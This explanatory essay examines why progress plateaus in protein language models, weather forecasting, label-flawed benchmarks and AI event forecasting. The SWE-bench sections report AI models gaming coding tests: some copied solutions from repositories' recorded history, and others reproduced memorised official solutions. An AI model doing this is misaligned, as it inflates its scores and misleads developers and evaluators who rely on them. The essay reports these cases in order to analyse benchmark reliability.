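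Beyond a certain size, protein language models become less accurate at predicting protein fitness. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists three families of models in which this happens. In ESM2, the versions with 650 million and 3 billion parameters beat the one with 15 billion. In xTrimoPGLM, 3 billion beats 10 and 100 billion, and in ProGen3, 1 and 3 billion beat 10 and 46 billion. Pascal Notin's 2025 post *Have we hit the scaling wall for protein language models?*, as summarised by arogozhnikov (2026), reports that accuracy levels off above about 1 billion parameters and declines above 5 billion, and that even simple methods that combine related sequences with known structures do better. Extra computing power doesn't make up for the difference. Epoch AI estimates that the top protein language models use about ten times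 as much computing power in training as specialised models such as AlphaFold.

Hou and colleagues trace the decline to overconfidence. Larger models are better at predicting natural residues, which they are trained to do. But if a model gives the natural residue a probability of 99.9% at every position, the other nineteen amino acids share the remaining 0.1%, and the model scores every mutation as very harmful. In experiments on the human protein PTEN, about 20% of mutations were harmful. The 150-million-parameter version of ESM2 predicted the mutations' effects on cell growth with a correlation of 0.55. The correlation was below 0.3 for both the smallest version, with 8 million parameters, and the largest, with 15 billion. The smallest scored most mutations as nearly harmless, while the largest scored most of them as very harmful.

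Across 154 sets of experiments, the models did best when they gave natural residues a typical probability of about 0.3. At that level, ESM2 models of every size were about equally accurate. This is good evidence that the decline comes from how researchers use the probabilities, which would make it a method limit. The explanation is incomplete, though, because Hou and colleagues can't say why increasing a model's size makes it much more confident about some proteins than about others. Even models that differed only in the random choices made during training sometimes gave considerably different results.

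Other researchers blame the data, the networks or the benchmark. *Protein Language Models* questions whether sequence databases represent the effects of mutations accurately enough for larger models to benefit. *From Words to Amino Acids* finds that in ESM2 models with 650 million parameters or more, the middle layers contribute the most and the later ones add little. Carlin objects to averaging very different experiments into one ProteinGym score. Some of the experiments measure how well a redesigned protein works with a particular molecule, but the model isn't given the identity of that molecule. This missing information limits scores on that part of the benchmark, however large the model is.

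A simple shortage of sequences seems less likely. *Scaling and Saturation Protein Language Models with Biological Data* trained models on yearly snapshots of a sequence database from 2011 to 2024 and found no sign that more data had stopped helping, although accuracy didn't rise every year.

The strongest evidence against a scaling wall comes from ProGen3. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* (Bhatnagar, 2025) reports that larger models can design working proteins from a wider range of families and gain more from further training on laboratory measurements. Large models that do worse on mutations after their original training can therefore do better once they have learned from examples of the task, because their size gives them an advantage that the original training didn't bring out.

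In a survey, arogozhnikov finds little sign that models without that extra training can get past the plateau. ProSST, which leads the survey's ProteinGym ranking, also uses protein structures, and its performance peaks at only about 110 million parameters. The survey suggests collecting more measurements of what proteins do, and reports that in one protein family, a set of laboratory measurements could replace a decade of collecting natural sequences.

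## Weather forecasting

Meteorologists argued that there is a limit to how far ahead anyone, however capable, can predict the weather. They made this argument decades before their forecasts came near that limit.

Meteorologists usually test a forecast on the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly half its sea-level value, because the winds around that height steer weather systems. They score it by anomaly correlation, which measures how well the forecast's departures from the seasonal average match the real ones. A perfect forecast scores 1, and meteorologists usually call a forecast skilful while it scores above 0.6. *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) puts the skilful range of the best physics-based model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), at about ten days, up from seven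 days three decades earlier.

### How small errors grow

A forecast begins with an estimate of the atmosphere's present state. A physics-based model then calculates the state a few minutes later, and repeats this until it reaches the day in question. The estimate is never exact, because measurements contain errors and don't cover the whole atmosphere. Two runs that start from almost identical states diverge until the weather they predict is no more alike than the weather on two random days of the same season.

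If errors double every T days, a starting state that is f times more accurate keeps a forecast useful for longer:

days gained = T · log2(f)

If forecast errors double every 1.5 days, a starting state ten times more accurate extends the forecast by about five days, because a tenfold increase in error takes about 3.3 doublings. This gain depends heavily on the doubling time, and estimates of that differ. An early model from the 1960s gave five days, and *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* traces the two-week figure back to that estimate. With a five-day doubling time, the same improvement would extend the forecast by more than two weeks.

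This arithmetic sets no limit, because every further tenfold improvement gains another five days. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the gains shrink, because errors grow faster at smaller scales. A thundercloud can form and collapse within hours, while a large storm system lasts for days. Errors in the clouds soon spoil the forecast of slightly larger motions, and then of still larger ones. Measuring at a finer scale delays this only by the time errors take to spread up from that scale, and that time gets shorter as the scale gets smaller.

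Whether the steps add up to a finite time depends on how much energy the small motions have. Let k be the wavenumber, which is larger for smaller motions. If energy falls in proportion to k^(−5/3), standard turbulence theory makes the time for each step proportional to k^(−2/3). Each halving of size then multiplies the time by about 0.63, and the total comes to

1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … ≈ 2.7

times the longest step. Even infinitely fine measurements would gain no more than that. If energy falls as k^(−3), every step takes equally long and the total has no limit. Zhang and colleagues point to growing evidence that errors in the atmosphere's medium-sized motions grow as they do in the −5/3 case.

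*Climatic Predictability* (Lorenz, 1975) gives rough estimates of how quickly forecast errors grow. Errors in the smallest motions reach their maximum size within a fraction of a day. After about a day, these small-scale errors have caused larger-scale errors of about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind, which then double every three days. At that rate, the wind error would reach sixteen metres per second, the speed of a near gale, after another twelve days, though in practice growth slows as errors approach their maximum. Lorenz concluded that day-to-day forecasts have an absolute limit of a few weeks.

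Nobody has proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, the standard description of a fluid, imply a limit on forecast length that a more exact starting state cannot remove. *The real butterfly effect* (2014) calls this an open question. The paper uses its title phrase for such a limit to distinguish it from ordinary chaos, in which small errors grow but a sufficiently exact starting state still allows a forecast of any length. It finds evidence for the limit in simulations and operational forecasts, but describes the effect as intermittent.

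### Testing the two-week limit

Zhang and colleagues estimated the limit by comparing forecasts from ECMWF's model with each other. They ran ten forecasts from each of six dates, three in winter and three in summer, varying the starting state slightly each time. In one set, the starting differences were about as large as current measurement errors, and in the other they were a tenth as large.

With present errors, the forecasts took 10 to 12 days to drift as far apart as they could. With errors a tenth as large, they took 14 to 15 days. One of the more accurate forecasts for early January 2016 still predicted that on day 15 northern Europe would be slightly warm and most of the United States extremely cold, but the cold spell occurred in northern Europe.

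They fitted the results to an equation for the error ε, scaled so that 1 is its maximum:

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

Here α is the growth rate of errors in large weather systems, and β is the rate at which small-scale motions add new error. If β is zero, a perfect start gives a perfect forecast forever, but if β is above zero, the error reaches half its maximum after ln(2 + α/β)/(α + β) days even from a perfect start. In the fitted equation, reducing the starting error to one part in ten billion extended the forecast by perhaps only hours or minutes more than the tenfold reduction did.

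The first improvements are the most valuable. Zhang and colleagues estimate that cutting the starting error by 20% would extend forecasts by a day and halving it would add two days, while a tenfold cut would add at most five. They also ran a pair of forecasts on an American model with a three-kilometre grid, and the errors grew similarly. Both models could still be wrong in the same way, because such experiments measure the sensitivity of a model rather than of the atmosphere itself. *Confronting the unpredictable* (Hosansky, 2019) reports that Falko Judt, who studied the question at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, puts the limit at two to three weeks.

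### Learned weather models

Several newer models, including GraphCast and GenCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather, and ECMWF's AIFS, are neural networks that forecast the weather without solving the equations of physics. They are trained on about forty years of past weather, mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction that combines observations with a physics-based model. They learn to predict the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead, and each prediction serves as the input for the next.

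*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson et al., 2026) reports that learned models beat the best physics-based models on common error measures for forecasts up to ten days ahead. Once trained, they run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. Weather centres have started putting them into service.

The useful range of forecasts has probably changed much less. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pangu-Weather's anomaly correlation stayed above 0.6 for 9.3 days in a test. Zhang and colleagues reported about ten days for ECMWF's physics-based model. The tests cover different dates and regions, so they can't show which model is better, but they give no sign that learning from data has added many days.

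It is too early to say whether the skill of learned models is levelling off. Physics-based forecasts gained about one day per decade. Even at that pace, learned models would gain only about a third of a day in three years, and a run of unusually easy or difficult weather could hide a gain that small. Physics-based models show diminishing returns from finer grids. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this partly to the small, fast motions that finer grids add, in which errors grow quickly.

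Learned models gain some of their advantage in error scores by blurring their forecasts. If a storm could end up in either of two places, a network trained to minimise the average squared error does best by forecasting a weaker storm in both. Early learned models therefore produced overly smooth maps and underestimated extreme wind and rain. GenCast avoids much of this by generating many separate possible forecasts. Learned models have also failed to forecast extremes more severe than anything in their training data.

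Neural networks learned to forecast the weather from forty years of records, which refutes an older estimate that forecasting from past data alone would take about 10^30 years of them. That estimate was for a method that searches the past for a day almost identical to today and copies what happened next. Neural networks need far less data because they learn general patterns and can apply what happened in one region to another, so the apparent shortage of data was largely a limit of the older method.

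### Skilful forecasts for 27 days, made afterwards

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, looked for starting states from which GraphCast could forecast well beyond two weeks. They began with the ordinary ERA5 state, ran a forecast and compared it with the weather that followed. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could calculate how a small change to each number in the starting state would affect the later error. They adjusted all the numbers in the direction that reduced it:

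new state = old state − η · (gradient of the error)

where η sets the size of the adjustment. They repeated this hundreds of times, first for a two-day forecast and then for longer ones.

They did this for two starting times on every day of 2020. After ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error on average than the ordinary ones, and the least improved had 77% less. For 61 of the dates, they extended the adjustment to 32 days. The anomaly correlation stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days, and the forecasts still had some detectable skill on day 33.

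Nobody could have issued these forecasts, because finding the adjusted state for 1 June requires knowing the weather until 3 July. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and present the result as proof that such starting states exist, not as a way of finding them in time.

The starting state contains only about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather it has to reproduce, so it can't simply store that weather. But small changes to the starting state of a chaotic model produce very different weather later. The procedure uses the real weather as a guide, so it can select a starting state that happens to lead to similar weather, even if that state isn't closer to the true state of the atmosphere on that day.

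Giving the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather reduced its error four days into the forecast by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, and made some forecasts worse. Pangu-Weather couldn't use all the adjusted information, which partly explains the smaller gain. But the result suggests that many of the adjustments compensated for GraphCast's errors and only some corrected the starting state.

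Getting the same range from better measurements would be very difficult. When Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast twice from slightly different states, the difference doubled about once a day. At that rate, extending useful forecasts from 10 to 27.5 days would require starting errors about 185,000 times smaller (2^17.5). This estimate is rough, but it comes from a model that lacks the rapid growth of tiny errors that worried Lorenz.

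### The missing butterfly effect

The main objection to using learned models to study the limit is that they lack this growth. In *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) found that errors in such models grow at about the same rate however small they are initially. Someone relying on such a model would wrongly conclude that better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. In a 2026 follow-up with more models, Selz and Craig found that some showed fast early growth and limited predictability, but only because of numerical noise.

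Chen and colleagues tested four models that produce a range of possible forecasts, and concluded that these models also struggle to reproduce the fast early growth of small errors. Their evidence for this is thin, because they used a single starting date, and at a scale of about 400 kilometres three of the models, including GenCast and AIFS, started with differences already as large as they could get. Only NeuralGCM, which combines learned components with physics, started with much smaller differences at that scale, and these did not grow as expected.

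Vonich and Hakim reply that they compared their forecasts with the real weather, not with another run of the same model. They argue that if tiny errors destroyed all predictability within two weeks, no starting state should produce a forecast that matches real weather for almost four weeks. They suggest that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large scales. Durran and Gingrich (2014) provide some independent support for the idea that large-scale errors matter more than Lorenz's argument implies. They studied simulations of two winter storms and concluded that errors in large-scale motions may often be what limits regional forecasts.

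The reply doesn't solve the problem of using later data. If small disturbances did alter the weather three weeks later, their effects were already in the data that Vonich and Hakim used to adjust the starting state. Lorenz's limit applies to forecasts made without those data.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues propose an explanation for both the missing error growth and the good forecasts. Training data leave out small, fast motions, so a model learns their average effect on larger ones without the errors they bring. The team tested this by training identical networks on different parts of the data from a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them about seven times more accurately than one trained on everything. But errors in its forecasts grew about eight times more slowly than in the toy atmosphere,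 so a network can forecast well and still make the system look more predictable than it is.

Pangu-Weather, which has separate networks for different time steps, showed a similar pattern. Its 24-hour network was skilful for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. Its one-hour network showed something like the butterfly effect but was skilful for only two days. Some of that loss of skill may come from errors that build up with each run, since the one-hour network has to run 24 times for each day of the forecast.

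The missing effect probably matters little for today's forecasts. Selz and Craig found in 2023 that large-scale errors the size of those in current forecasts grow mostly as they should. The effect's absence does matter when someone uses these models to estimate how much further ahead forecasts could reach.

### What a better forecaster could gain

Forecasters could start from a better state by taking more measurements or by making better use of existing ones. Vonich and Hakim's results give a rough idea of how much the second approach might achieve. On average, their adjustments strengthened the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Weather balloon measurements also suggest that ERA5 underestimates the strength of part of this circulation, so an analyst could find this error without knowing the future. But adding the average adjustment to every starting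 state reduced GraphCast's errors by only 1 to 2%. Nearly all the improvement came from adjustments specific to each date, which Vonich and Hakim could find only from the weather that followed.

Better methods might still infer some of those details from existing measurements, so part of the gap between ten days and two weeks may be a method limit. The rest is an information limit, which greater intelligence can't overcome without new measurements. If Lorenz was right, the two-week limit is also an information limit, but better instruments could barely extend it. It isn't a task limit, because the weather three weeks from now will have a definite outcome, and a perfect forecast of it would score 1.

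Forecasters can predict further ahead if they predict in less detail. Vonich and Hakim cite a study in which ensemble forecasts, which average out random errors over many runs, had some skill up to about 23 days ahead. Lorenz suggested in 1975 that sea temperatures, which change slowly, might make the average weather of a coming month or season partly predictable, even if forecasters couldn't predict which days would be wet.

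## Image and coding tests with wrong answer keys

Unlike weather forecasts, which are eventually checked against the actual weather, answers on image recognition and programming tests are checked against a key that people wrote. If some of the key is wrong, scores can stop rising because of this measurement limit while the systems are still improving. Experimental errors cap protein structure scores in a similar way, but a wrong label on a photograph is much easier to correct because someone can look at the picture again.

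### How high a perfect system can score

If a fraction e of a test's official answers are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly is marked wrong on that fraction and scores 1 − e. For example, it scores 90% when 10% of the official answers are wrong.

A real system gets some share a of the soundly marked questions right. It also agrees with the key on some share m of the wrongly marked ones, so

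score = a(1 − e) + m · e

Since a can't be more than 1, a system with a score of s must have

m ≥ (s − (1 − e)) / e

If 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, a system that scores 93% must have given the key's wrong answer to at least 30% of the faulty questions. With a thousand possible answers, that hardly ever happens by luck. Either the system has learned the errors, or the 10% estimate is too high.

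Wrong answer keys have little visible effect on a score curve before it flattens. If 10% of the answers are wrong, a system that improves from 50% to 60% on the correctly keyed questions still gains nine points on the whole test. The gains stop only when it answers all the correctly keyed questions right.

### ImageNet and the human score

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and for more than a decade it was the main test of image recognition. Its makers searched the internet for pictures of each category and then asked people whether the object was there. Each picture has one official label.

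Early ImageNet results were usually top-5 error rates, the share of images for which the official label isn't among the system's five best guesses. The well-known human figure of 5.1% comes from one well-trained annotator. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), GoogLeNet, that year's winning program, missed 6.8% of the same images. A second annotator missed 12.0% of a smaller sample, about twice as many as GoogLeNet did.

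*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (February 2015) reported a program with an error of 4.94%, to its authors' knowledge the first published result to beat the human figure of 5.1%. The paper added that this didn't make machine vision better than human vision in general. The human mistakes came mostly from confusing similar things, such as the 120 kinds of dog, and from not knowing that a category existed. The 5.1% therefore measured how well one person had learned a long list of categories and wasn't a ceiling. The 2014 paper estimated a best-case human error of 2.4%, though from only 204 images.

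### Relabelling the pictures

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new labels for the 50,000 images that developers usually test on. Programs generated candidate labels, and where these differed from the official label, five people judged each candidate. An image could now have several correct labels, and naming any of them counted as right.

By this standard the original labels scored only 90.0%. Two programs scored slightly higher, at about 90.5%, so they were more accurate than the answer key used to grade them. Recent progress also looked smaller. Among the weaker half of the programs, each extra point on the old labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones, but among the stronger half it came with only 0.51. The ranking hardly changed, with only two pairs of neighbours swapping places in the full list of results.

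Part of the lost progress came from programs learning how the labels were made. A photograph of a desktop computer nearly always shows a monitor and a keyboard too, and ImageNet has categories for all three. A system that picked at random among the correct labels would match the official one in 29.9% of the "desktop computer" pictures, but two of the best programs matched it in 71.1%. They could learn to do this without seeing the test answers, because the same process produced the training labels. Picking at random is a rather low standard, since a person naming the main object would probably choose the computer more often than the desk. But Beyer and colleagues found the same pattern across 253 ambiguous categories.

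Estimates of e for ImageNet vary. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used an algorithm to flag likely errors and human reviewers to check them. It found errors in at least 3.3% of labels on average across ten test sets, and in about 6% of ImageNet's. Despite the paper's title, correcting or removing the errors did not change the models' ranking.

In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues examined the 676 apparent mistakes their program made on 20,000 images that already had expert labels. A panel of five reviewed them all and decided that 298 were correct, unclear or due to labelling errors. For one picture, the panel recognised a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis and concluded that the program was right to call a yellow car a taxi. The review raised the program's score from 96.3% to 97.9%.

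About 40% of the remaining mistakes were ones most people wouldn't make, such as calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle. That is about 150 obvious mistakes in 20,000 pictures, so the program still had a little real room to improve. But the review could hardly lower the program's score, because the panel checked only answers that the old key had marked wrong and left in place any points the program had earned by repeating wrong labels.

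In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), a team in Prague, redid all 50,000 labels using seven trained annotators and suggestions from AI models. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, including those on the 3.8% of pictures that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A perfect system would therefore score at most 88% on the original key. EVA-02, the best program they tested, scores 90.7%. By the formula above, it must give the key's wrong answer on at least 23% of the wrongly labelled pictures. The true share is probably higher, because a third of all pictures have several correct labels and even a perfect system would often choose a different one from the key.

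The table gives accuracy on the old and new labels, excluding pictures with no valid category. The last column covers only pictures that have a single correct label and were originally labeled wrong.

| Model | Original labels | New labels | New labels, where the original was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% |
| SigLIP2 | 85.8% | 88.4% | 43.0% |
| DINOv3 | 86.5% | 87.7% | 35.9% |
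| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% |

Correcting the labels raised the score of GPT-5.4, a general model that answers questions about images, by five points. It barely raised the score of EVA-02, which had trained on ImageNet's own labels. EVA-02 had been getting credit for wrong answers that matched the wrong labels, so it lost about as many points from the correction as it gained. GPT-5.4 was right more often than EVA-02 on the mislabelled pictures, although it was far behind overall.

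This also explains why the rankings changed so little in earlier studies, which mostly compared models that had been trained on the same labels and had the same tendencies. When Volkov and colleagues compared models with different training, SigLIP2, which had been trained on captions, overtook DINOv3.

Nobody can say exactly how much room for improvement is left, because it depends on which corrected labels are used. On roughly the same 20,000 images, EVA-02 scores 96.3% with an earlier set of expert labels and 91.2% with the new ones, leaving an error of about 4% or 9%. The Prague annotators weren't experts on wildlife, and the suggestions they saw may have swayed them.

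### SWE-bench Verified

Auditors often start with the questions that systems get wrong, and these are more likely than average to have wrong answer keys. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found wrong labels on about 36% of the pictures in ImageNet-Hard, a test made of images that programs tend to misclassify. That is three times the rate in ImageNet as a whole, although the estimate relies partly on one annotator. The same caution applies to the best-known audit of a coding test.

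SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads a report of a bug or a missing feature and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI had already cleaned up the benchmark once, in 2024, by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500.

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the test caused the slow progress. OpenAI chose the 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

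That percentage can't be applied to the whole test, since OpenAI picked the problems because they were hard to pass. If the other 362 problems are sound, the flaws affect 16% of the test and the ceiling is about 84%, not far above the best score at the time.

The most common flaw was a test that required details the problem never mentioned. In one case, the hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a working solution fails if it uses any other name. Other tests check for work the problem didn't ask for. One problem describes a single bug, but the original programmers had fixed three at once, and the tests cover all three.

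GPT-5.2 still passed the tests for 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve. In one, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the project had introduced this parameter around that version. The projects are public, so their later code and release notes can easily end up in training data. When OpenAI used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each reproduced the official solution or exact problem details for some tasks.

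Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had gained in six months. Earlier models may have solved some of them from memory too, so memory doesn't necessarily explain the whole gain. But a score of 80.9% could come from a very strong model whose correct solutions were sometimes rejected by faulty tests, or from a weaker model that had memorized some of the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test instead of repairing it, and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

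### SWE-bench Pro

The replacement lasted about five months. By July 2026, the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined these under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the test. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both may have missed some broken tasks.

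If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could legitimately score above 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. This is possible partly because "broken" includes tasks whose tests are too lenient and accept incomplete solutions. The engineers gave this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Excluding those tasks from the engineers' count of broken tasks still leaves a ceiling of about 75%.

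Models may have scored higher than the faulty tests should allow by guessing unstated requirements or by cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history. Copying can raise a model's score above that limit without improving its programming ability.

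OpenAI's figure may also be too high for this purpose. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audits the whole set and judges 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That would put the ceiling between 76 and 85%, so the best score of 80.3% could have been reached without cheating. This outside check is useful because OpenAI competes on the tests it audits. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and, again, didn't publish corrected scores.

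### FrontierMath

The research group Epoch AI did correct its test, FrontierMath. The test is a set of very difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems, and a program checks the answers. Errors had turned up before the full audit. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 a faulty grader had been rejecting correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2. The hardest tier has 48 private problems, so each such mistake lowers a model's score by about two percentage points.

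In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives a higher final count, saying that the 12 June version corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%. If all these errors had made the official answers wrong, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored 58% on the original version.

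All the models scored higher on the corrected version of the test, and their ranking stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The errors in the old version had therefore understated the models' ability. Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 ranked first, scoring 87% on the easier tiers and 88% on the hardest. It could not have scored that high on the old version without repeating many of the errors.

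Training on test problems is harder when they are unpublished, but OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to some of the unpublished problems. That access can't be the main reason for the high scores, because an Anthropic model scored highest on the corrected test.

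## Forecasting events and persuading people

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect machines to stop near the human level at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections and at persuading people to act against their own interests. They made this prediction while the best human forecasters were still ahead of AI systems. Most claims about ceilings explain a plateau that has already occurred, so this one is unusually easy to test.

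Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasting and persuasion both have a high irreducible error, meaning unavoidable mistakes that occur because the outcome depends partly on chance. They think trained people are already close to that limit, especially when working in teams with simple software tools, so a more capable machine could do only slightly better.

*AI as Normal Technology* also argues that chess gives people the wrong idea about what greater intelligence can achieve. In a set of slides on the subject, Narayanan says that "most tasks aren't like chess" and distinguishes three limits on human ability: computational limits, as in chess, intrinsic limits, as in writing, and knowledge limits, as in medical research. A chess player who could calculate faster would improve a great deal, because everything they need to know is on the board, but a medical researcher who thought faster would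 still have to wait for the results of a trial.

The essay adds that AlphaZero needed only hours to learn chess by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because their mistakes on real roads can do serious damage. But this comparison is about learning speed, and a system that learns slowly can still end up far above human level.

### The best possible forecast

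Forecasters usually give a probability, and the Brier score measures how far it was from what happened. If f is the forecast and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

Brier score = (f − o)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question. If the event has a true probability p, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

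Better judgment can reduce only the second term. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, the best forecast is 0.7, and its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A forecast of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.22. Someone who knows nothing and says 50% has an expected score of 0.25, only 0.04 worse than the best forecast.

A score of 0.21 can therefore be the best possible, even though it isn't close to zero. Nobody can observe p for a single election, so we can't subtract the best possible score from the actual one the way we could for checkers.

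The first term is also irreducible only for a given amount of information. If an unpublished poll would raise the probability of a candidate's victory from 0.7 to 0.9, someone who had seen it would have an expected score of 0.09. As with weather forecasts, better data can move the limit, at least until only real chance remains. A machine might therefore beat people by finding and reading more than any person can, without having better judgment.

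### Football games and foreign policy

The best-developed case that people are near the limit of forecasting comes from Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the markets' errors were only 3% smaller than those of simple statistical models for American football games and 6% smaller for films' box office takings. Perhaps the simple models already captured most of what anyone could predict.

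Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately make games unpredictable, for example by capping salaries so no team can buy all the best players. In the football data, the markets beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.04 Brier points. On Metaculus, a forecasting site with mostly geopolitical questions, professional forecasters beat that forecast by 0.13. Their score was therefore about 0.12, which is what a perfect forecaster would get if every event had an 86% chance of happening. So world events are easier to predict than football, but this doesn't show how close the professionals are to the limit.

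The 2010 study had already partly addressed this objection. In its analysis of only the games between a winning and a losing team, the best market still had an error of 13.0 points, against 13.5 for a simple model. Alexander isn't convinced, because these are still football games.

Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top human forecasters at about 70%, and uses three analogies to estimate the ceiling. On a scale where professionals score about 35 and perfect foresight scores 100, his estimates are 56, 65 and 85. If a market gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen, a forecaster at these ceilings would on average say 54%, 56% or 62%. He calls this napkin math, and the highest figure assumes that human forecasters are as far from the limit as chess grandmasters are. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that assumption, so the figure can't count as evidence against them.

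### Machines against superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study found that they could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

The Forecasting Research Institute compares superforecasters with AI systems on ForecastBench, a test whose questions don't yet have answers when the forecasters submit predictions, so models can't have memorised the answers. In the paper that introduced the test, *ForecastBench* (2024), superforecasters beat the best language models. They still led in every category when the institute adopted a new scoring scale in March 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

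In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap like the observed one 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14 to 16%. These results don't show a difference in accuracy, but they don't rule one out.

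ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. Dataset questions ask about regularly published numbers such as share prices, and in early results 17 AI entries ranked ahead of the superforecasters on these. Market questions come from forecasting sites and more often concern one-off events. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the median superforecaster on market questions.

The human forecasts in this comparison are out of date, however. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that these superforecasters worked mostly alone and seldom updated their forecasts, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result. Teams forecast better than individuals, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about teams.

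Another problem with the market questions is that contestants can see the current market price and may simply repeat it. Good Judgment cites the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) counted 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by 11 August. Of those with enough finished market questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price they received, and none reliably did better. Cassi's system and the median superforecaster came closest.

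Both may be near the limit of what anyone could predict, or both may be relying on the same market price. The 630 draws between two checkers programs in 2004 raised a similar doubt, which the proof later resolved, but no such proof will be possible for forecasting.

Some AI traders seem to beat the market. The Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch has gained 6% since June on $100,000 by betting where its AI disagrees with prices on the exchange Kalshi. A developer of Preseen, another AI forecaster, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so luck and selection may account for much of it. FutureSearch's 6% gain over one summer isn't conclusive either.

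### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus runs two kinds of contest, and they give different impressions. One kind, its tournaments for bots, compares AI systems with selected professional forecasters. Metaculus (2026) said in February that the professionals were still ahead and that AI might overtake them by mid-2027. *AI forecasting in 2026* still found the professionals ahead of every individual bot.

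These comparisons can rest on few questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) counted only 48 in the Metaculus series that could be used to compare language models with people, and some were about podcast rankings. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 90% chance, another gives it 60%, and it doesn't happen. Their scores on that question are 0.81 and 0.36. That one question moves the gap between their averages over 48 questions by almost 0.01, compared with the professionals' total advantage over guessing of 0.13.

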